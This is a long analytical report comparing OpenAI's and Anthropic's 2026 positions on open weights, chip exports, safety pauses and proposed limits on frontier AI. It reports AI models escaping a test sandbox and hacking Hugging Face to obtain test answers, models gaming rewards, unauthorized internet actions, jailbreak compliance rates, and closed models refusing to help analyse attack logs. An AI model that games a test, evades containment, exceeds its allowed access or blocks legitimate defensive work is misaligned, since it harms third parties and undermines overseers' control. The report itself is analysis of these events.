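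Supporters also see a danger in leaving the most powerful models with a few companies. A closed model can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and when there are only a few suppliers, a failure at one can cause widespread disruption. Altman uses much the same argument about concentrated power to justify wide access to ChatGPT. But a billion people using one company's service still depend on that company's decisions, so the argument supports open weights more than it supports OpenAI's main products.

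The July attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of open-weight models their best example. When the company tried to analyze logs of what OpenAI's agents had done, commercial closed models refused to help because the material looked dangerous. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used open models on its own machines instead. Programs that give vetted users more access, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access, could prevent some of these refusals without publishing any weights. But a company under attack may not have applied in advance, and it may not want to send its logs to the developer whose agents broke in.

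In reply, Amodei questioned the letter's claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defenses would take years to develop and distribute. The signatories compared open weights to open-source software, whose users find and repair flaws together. That comparison works for bugs, which everyone wants to fix, but not for a model's ability to help make a weapon, because the people who want that ability will keep the old copy. The signatories conceded that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

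Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028* cited a federal test in which DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. This shows that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, which is a separate problem from open weights. OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss are better evidence about openness, because its researchers removed refusals from a model the company had carefully trained to refuse.

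Almost everyone in the dispute stood to profit from their position. Nvidia sells more chips when more organizations run models, and Replit builds products on models it does not make. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, and free models could force down their prices. David Sacks wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. Those motives are a good reason to distrust a company's general claims about security, but they don't show whether a particular model is safe to publish. After the outcry, the administration dropped the proposed restrictions for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

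### Selling AI and chips abroad

Altman's case for spreading AI between countries goes back to a 2024 opinion article in The Washington Post. He argued that either the United States and its allies build AI and share its benefits, or authoritarian governments use it to strengthen their power. *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) compares this argument with Anthropic's demand for tighter controls on chips. The two positions differ, but neither company wants to sell advanced chips to China, and both want other countries to use American AI.

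OpenAI and Anthropic made their most detailed proposals about the Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. Only 18 close allies could import advanced chips freely, while countries such as Poland and Israel faced caps (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI set out its plan in Lehane's March 2025 submission to the White House, and Anthropic set out its plan in *Securing America's compute advantage* (April 2025).

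| Buyers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | Admit more countries that commit to democratic AI principles and pose little smuggling risk; remove caps on computing power | Keep the light restrictions on close allies |
| Middle tier | Limit it to countries that have let controlled chips leak; help them move up | Let countries with secure data centers buy more through agreements between governments; require licenses for smaller purchases |
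| China and other adversaries | Keep strict chip controls, possibly extend them, and deny access to "democratic AI systems" | Keep strict controls and spend more on enforcement |

In practice, the companies therefore disagreed mostly about the middle tier. Under the rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could get the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $40 million, without a license. Anthropic wanted this limit lowered because smugglers could make repeated purchases just below it. OpenAI wanted most of these countries in the top tier, where they would face no caps.

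OpenAI's plan for China also conflicted with its own open-weight release. Lehane wanted to prohibit China from using democratic AI systems, but five months later OpenAI published gpt-oss, which developers in China could download as easily as those in the United States. Export controls can restrict chips and accounts far more effectively than published files.

President Trump rescinded the diffusion rule and turned to promoting American AI abroad, including through large deals with Gulf states, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). This policy was closer to OpenAI's approach. In January 2026, his administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Amodei called this "crazy" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

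In *2028*, Anthropic argued that Chinese laboratories have the talent to compete but not the chips. It cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic wanted Washington to crack down on chip smuggling, close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and prevent Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centers, which export law did not then cover. It thought these measures, together with action against distillation, might give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also supported the administration's efforts to export American AI.

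Altman doubted that export controls alone would work. After the gpt-oss release, he warned that Washington might control the wrong thing and that China might build its own chip factories or find workarounds. Kimi K3 partly supports both men's views. Moonshot came close to the American frontier despite years of controls, but three days after the launch it stopped accepting subscribers because it did not have enough computing capacity. Publishing the weights let organizations with their own chips run the model themselves.

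Brookings, a Washington research institute, argued for looser export controls and warned that badly designed ones had often backfired. It drew on an argument by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman that the choice depends largely on how soon superintelligence arrives. If it arrives soon, a lead of a year or two could matter far more than lost chip sales. If progress levels off, the United States may have given up a large market and encouraged China to build a rival industry. Sullivan himself called the decision to loosen the controls "nuts".

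OpenAI's commercial interest is clear in its plan, which described the world in terms of its "Total Addressable Market", a phrase companies use for everyone they might sell to. A wider top tier would give OpenAI more customers and more places to build data centers. Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them, so it would lose little directly from a ban on sales to China, and the ban would hold back some of its competitors. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, again more than OpenAI, and that export controls were among its main subjects.

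Anthropic's position has caused some friction with Nvidia, however. Its 2025 submission described smugglers hiding processors in fake baby bumps and packing them alongside live lobsters, and The American Bazaar recalled that Nvidia reacted angrily to the smuggling claims. Nvidia supplies Anthropic with chips and, as Semafor noted when Amodei attacked the H200 sales, is also one of its major investors.

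## Delays for safety reasons, August to November 2026

Earlier disputes were mostly about what other people might do with a powerful model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company while OpenAI was testing them. After that, both companies had to decide whether to keep training and using models they might not be able to contain.

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some work between August and November 2026, and news reports called most of these decisions pauses. But a company can stop training a model while its staff keep using it, or train a model it never releases, so the table lists training, internal use and public release separately. The table refers to both pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks by trial and error and gets a reward for succeeding.

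| 2026 | Company | Training | Internal use and testing | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | OpenAI | Pauses reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks | Stops research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; shuts down a prototype | |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Slows development of Astra | Pauses work on Astra that does not meet new security rules | Slows Astra's release |
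| August | Anthropic | Pauses higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | Pauses outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | |
| 14 August | Anthropic | Reports no broad slowdown | Reports heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" | Has no plan to release Model 2 |
| 28 August | OpenAI | Restarts a large run it had held back | | |
| Early September | OpenAI | Still holds back some smaller experiments | | Releases Astra with limits on cyber work |
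| Early September | Anthropic | | | Updates Fable and Mythos so that safeguards intervene less |
| November | Anthropic | Delays its next pretraining run to January | | Keeps current models on sale |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work and had closed the test system off from the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that the models had got out through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public was already using, and a more capable prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

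OpenAI thought the models had fixated on a narrow goal. Redwood Research, a safety research group that OpenAI brought in, likewise concluded that the models were pursuing a score rather than a long-term plan (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff on call let the evaluation continue. OpenAI then took a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face, whose security team had already detected and stopped them.

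At OpenAI's request, outside researchers at Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, wrote a 91-page analysis of part of this. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report is the main source for the June alarm and the company's response after the attack.

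### OpenAI's pause and the release of Astra

OpenAI stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or reach the internet, then let them resume one by one as engineers secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release.

Astra, which had played no part in the attack, did so well in cyber tests that OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, the top rating in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

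The public learned of the two-week training pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with much of the work on Astra. OpenAI admitted that its monitors had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Under the new rules, OpenAI expects staff to stop an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, and this use would continue after the pause.

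OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system, using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. When testers used known tricks to get prohibited help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated some of the conditions of the July incident and gave models a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

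Those are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the second test around an incident it already understood, so the test can't show how Astra would behave in a situation nobody has anticipated. With a refusal rate of 91.5%, a persistent attacker will also sometimes get past the model, so a lot depends on the monitoring around it.

OpenAI initially offered Astra's advanced security abilities only to a small group of testers and planned to add approved defenders later. Everyone else would get the model with monitors that might interrupt harmless work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a ChatGPT user may have to review a flagged action, while a task running through the API stops.

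Fortune reported the public debut of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI's first warning. OpenAI's posts do not give the original launch date, so it is hard to know how long the delay was. In *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), a Fortune interview published on 15 September, Altman called the July escape the company's biggest single wake-up call. He said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it.

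### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic published its 186-page Risk Report on 14 August, a week after OpenAI's warning about Astra and four days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic held that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip" because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

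Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", citing the recent security incidents. It also revealed Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and was heavily used by staff for coding and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never intends to release, so it does not count as a launch held back for safety. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that Anthropic was less confident about Model 2's risks than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

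Keeping a model from the public does little about the dangers that the report concentrated on, because a misaligned model can sabotage safety research or copy itself out of the company while only employees are using it. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was glad that Anthropic had first tried Model 2 in the parts of the company with better controls. On a test built from research problems that Anthropic had already solved, Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff.

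Part of Anthropic's case for low risk was that a model could not carry out a catastrophic plan without thinking about it a great deal, and that monitors would catch that thinking at least once. Mowshowitz was skeptical. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and broke into real systems in three incidents, but the company found out only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its records. His opinion of Anthropic still improved moderately because it had volunteered a lot of unflattering information.

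Some of that information weakens the claim that no pause was needed. Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The conclusion holds only if the company follows its safeguards, so it is less reassuring when the same report describes a long failure to apply one.

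### The pause Anthropic disclosed later

On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. In addition to the three incidents Anthropic had found in its records, the British AI Security Institute had reported another on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. For several weeks, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which models learn. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting manual review. Anthropic had also stopped outside organizations from running cyber tests on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own.

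Anthropic gave no start date for its pause, but it lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 31 August, so it had probably begun by the middle of the month. Anthropic had therefore probably halted some of the same kind of training when Axios contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's confidence. Anthropic's confidence and its pause are compatible, because a company can pause work that its safety policy allows. But people who read in mid-August that Anthropic saw no need for a pause got a poor idea of what it was doing.

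Anthropic had also slowed down earlier in the year without much publicity. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model started gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found faults in more than a tenth of them. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

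An experiment suggests that these repairs were worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test system and attack other computers, and it gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models behaved much better in the same cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic suspects that flaws it had failed to remove contributed to the summer's incidents, but it doesn't think they were the only cause.

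### Looser Claude, limited Astra

Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos in the same week that OpenAI announced its limits on Astra. Customers had complained about the first versions' cost, data storage rules and refusals of legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

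These figures do not establish that Claude became more dangerous, because a count of interventions does not show how many dangerous requests get through, which matters most for safety. A filter may intervene less because its developer has decided to tolerate more risk, or because it has become better at distinguishing harmless medical questions from dangerous ones. Anthropic wrote that it was deploying Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, which suggests that it had adjusted the filters rather than removed them.

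The comparison with OpenAI was also a little unfair to Anthropic. OpenAI was launching a new model, while Anthropic was updating one that it had first released in June with unusually strict safeguards. OpenAI also planned to start with strict safeguards and relax them later, writing that Astra's would at first cause "more friction than we ultimately intend".

### METR's review of the August report

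In its August report, Anthropic also estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a doubling of the pace of progress through automated research is an early warning sign. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup as significant but short of a doubling.

Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR was allowed to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

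METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the measurement. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It had unusually good access for this work. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, conducted about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

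METR's findings show that Anthropic expressed more doubt to an outside evaluator than it did publicly about a question that its safety commitments depend on. The uncertainty is too great for the findings to show that Anthropic's public statement was false. Crossing the threshold would not by itself have forced a pause, because the commitments also depend on what competitors have.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It explained in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how one laboratory sped up could help others do the same. But the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see.

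### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted more time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The delay affects the start of training, although Nolan's headline describes it as a pause on release. Anthropic's current models stayed available, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

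Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

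The delay may set Anthropic back by less than that. Researchers can keep preparing data and running small experiments while they wait, and Anthropic might make up some of the time in later stages of training. Its staff changes look like a bigger setback. In recent months it had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no date for their return. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

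The announcement also followed growing criticism from Anthropic's former allies. On the day it went public, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. Amodei presented the delay as Anthropic's own initiative, and it may well have been, but the company also needed to repair its reputation.

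### Why they slowed down at different times

Much of the contrast in August came from the companies' different rules. OpenAI's framework had a threshold for cyberattacks, and once the company could not rule out that Astra had passed it, OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards before continuing. Anthropic's report concentrated on misalignment, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz understood the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough to include, but thought it odd to leave them out. If Anthropic had built a model with Astra's hacking abilities, it would not necessarily have treated them in its report as a reason to stop.

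The incidents also differed. OpenAI's models had escaped from a system designed to contain them, so the company had reason to distrust its whole research network. Anthropic's models already had internet access, which an outside organization had accidentally left open in one set of tests and the British institute had deliberately provided in the other. Anthropic could fairly regard this as partly a problem with how others ran its tests. But it also conceded that Claude had been willing to do real harm to complete a narrow task, and may have explained away evidence that its targets were real.

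The plans to go public do little to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI treated their customers differently. Commercial pressure is the obvious explanation for the updates to Claude, because customers had asked for fewer refusals and Anthropic expected to publish its prospectus within weeks. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and in the same week it warned customers that its new model would interrupt their work. A company about to go public needs growth, but it also needs to avoid another attack like the one in July. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced its delay, so investors did not seem alarmed, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

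OpenAI also had to think about keeping its employees. Several leaders of its safety work had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort not to release misaligned models, but that more researchers would have left without a pause.

The August headlines overstated how far the two companies had swapped roles. Both stopped some reinforcement learning for weeks after their models attacked real systems. They differed more in what they told the public. Anthropic first defended its safeguards, then disclosed its pause two weeks later. OpenAI was the more cautious company in August in that it held back a large training run and slowed Astra's release.

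### What outsiders could verify

Customers could see when a model went on sale and how often its safeguards interrupted them, but they could not check whether a company had paused training. The evidence for OpenAI's two-week pause, Anthropic's pause of several weeks and the delay until January comes almost entirely from the companies. METR's staff arrived at Anthropic on 12 August and may have been there for part of its pause, but they were studying how fast research was accelerating. Both companies chose METR to look into their incidents, which is better than an internal review, although OpenAI also chose which week METR would examine.

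Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". To him, serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was more positive about OpenAI's pause. She argued that laboratories should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, and that pacing does not mean a fixed-length delay.

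Toner thought outsiders would need to know whether a company's model was safer after a six-week stop, as well as have proof that the company had stopped. Freedman doubted that even the companies could easily tell whether their models were safer. He expected how long and how hard they tried to depend on market pressure and on how difficult it is to verify alignment from the inside.

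## Proposals to slow frontier development, September to November 2026

Over the summer, the companies had decided for themselves when to pause, and outsiders could hardly check those decisions. In September, Amodei and Altman began to argue for limits that would slow the whole industry. They agreed on the aim almost at once, but by the end of November they had published quite different ideas about what the limits should measure and who should enforce them.

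### Amodei's September plan

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal fanatically and attack targets unrelated to its task. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm might take over the entire internet through hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

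Under Amodei's proposal, which he calls pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and protect them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from how today's models misbehave, so he expected even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This timing suits Anthropic, which spent much of the period since 2023 catching up with OpenAI. The argument could still be right, but it depends on companies using the extra time for safety work.

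Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei wrote in November that it had begun working with such evaluators. An embedded evaluator could notice a training run omitted from the company's published reports, which an auditor reading those reports would probably miss. But until a law requires the arrangement, the company chooses its evaluators and can end their access.

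Amodei also wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Meanwhile, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, even though it is difficult to verify what authoritarian governments do. He did not expect these steps to happen strictly in order. In November he welcomed the White House's work on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a modest first step toward that coordination.

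### Altman's response

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Altman then published a longer response, which Kanchwala summarized in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Altman wrote that pacing meant accepting slower progress than OpenAI could otherwise make, but not stopping. He wanted to avoid both humanity losing control to AI and a single company or country using AI to impose its worldview on everyone else.

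Altman differed from Amodei on how outsiders should check a company's work. He was "excited by ideas like independent auditors" but, in Kanchwala's account, did not promise anyone employee-like access. He put more weight on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI now writes one before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. Altman thought the older safety frameworks had focused too much on releasing finished models. A safety case comes early enough to stop a dangerous training run, but the company that wants to start the run is also the one that writes it.

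Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but wrote that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to act. He thought OpenAI would most clearly need government help on international matters. In September OpenAI called for US-led international standards, and Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In June he had wanted an international organization that could slow development. Shared standards are easier for governments to agree on than such an organization, but they would slow development only if they set a limit and somebody enforced it.

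The warnings came as both companies prepared to sell shares and the midterm elections approached. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, quoted Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, who complained that talk of existential risk was distracting from existing harms, such as the military use of AI to kill people. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. President Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

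### What the White House accord requires

Despite Trump's view, the laboratories signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Altman later described it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for making AI systems safer. Amodei said it also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary. A company that ignored it might be embarrassed, but it would not be fined, and no agency could make it stop training or withdraw a model.

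VandeHei and Allen observed that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The accord did give the companies an agreed setting for discussing common standards, and Altman cited it in November when he asked competitors to consider OpenAI's proposed measure of progress. Such a setting is useful to companies that already want to slow down together, but it does not protect them from a company that does not want to.

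### The two statements of 30 November

Both companies published new proposals on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch by OpenAI. Amodei asked for legislation in the second of his pacing essays because he did not think the public should rely on big technology companies to regulate themselves. He argued that a single careless company could endanger everyone, no matter how safely the others operated.

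Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, set out the five elements Amodei wants in any law:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
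- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

In June Amodei had asked for a power to block or reverse releases. He now wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training a model at all. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called this something close to a license to train. Parekh also noted that in September Amodei had considered having the government either limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security. Amodei now prefers thresholds because they let a company move faster by making its models safer.

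For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most four new generations of models a year, a 60-day wait six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. Two weeks will therefore hardly slow a company that takes months to train a model, although staff will have time to test the model before it starts writing the company's research code. Older models could presumably keep doing research during the wait. A developer might avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last.

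OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Altman and Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should make the same commitment.

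As another reason for limits, they warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Most safety testing does not address this risk. Under Amodei's rules, a model that passed its tests and had strong enough safeguards could be far more capable than people, as long as the industry did not get there too fast. OpenAI's limit could still apply to such a model. This is a surprisingly strong position for a company that has long argued for putting more powerful AI in more hands. But human abilities are hard to define for this purpose. If they include what people can do with AI's help, each new model could raise the limit for the next.

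| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the limits would measure | Risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other national security threats; the rate of progress | AI's capability relative to people, with perplexity as a shared measure |
| When a developer would have to wait | When the government found an unacceptable risk, and for 60 to 90 days before a new model helped build the next | At each threshold, until it had shown that its safeguards were sufficient |
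| Who would check | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| Who would enforce the limits | The government, under a law | Not specified |
| What the company already does | A 14-day wait; embedded evaluators | Publishes perplexity scores; writes safety cases before major training runs |
| What it leaves blank | What counts as a significant jump in capability, an unacceptable risk or too fast a pace | Where the first limit should be and what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it |

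Parekh described the two proposals as "Same direction, very different brakes." Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep careful laboratories from falling behind, and wrote that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". That is a good argument for enforcement, but their statement doesn't include any. Amodei's plan has an enforcer, but it depends on Congress and on an agency that can judge frontier models well enough to stop their training.

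### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered common safety measures more urgent.

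To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. Suppose the passage has three words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

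Perplexity would be convenient for setting limits because it is a single number that developers can calculate for every new model. It also has an advantage over training compute, the measure most laws use. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, argued that much of the recent acceleration came from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power would not account for such gains, but perplexity would reflect them if the model predicted text better. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

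The most serious drawback is that perplexity measures only the results of pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models are almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI learned to train models that reason through problems, mostly by improving the later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity would have barely reflected that change.

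Comparing companies is also difficult, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose a second model splits the third word of the example into two tokens but gives the whole passage the same probability, 1/64. It makes four predictions instead of three, so its perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8, instead of 4, even though it is no better at predicting the passage. Measuring predictions per character would fix this, but the companies would still have to test their models on the same text, which none of them could have used in training. OpenAI admitted that it had tested its models on only a small amount of such text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be a product of the measurement.

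Nobody has shown which abilities appear at which perplexity score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, wrote that nobody had predicted the scores at which particular capabilities would appear. Perplexity may therefore help show how fast models are improving without showing where a limit should go. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by tying its first threshold to whether people can monitor a model, but then the monitoring test matters more than the score. Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not named a concrete alternative and called on it to publish its perplexity scores too.

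### The leaked Anthropic bill

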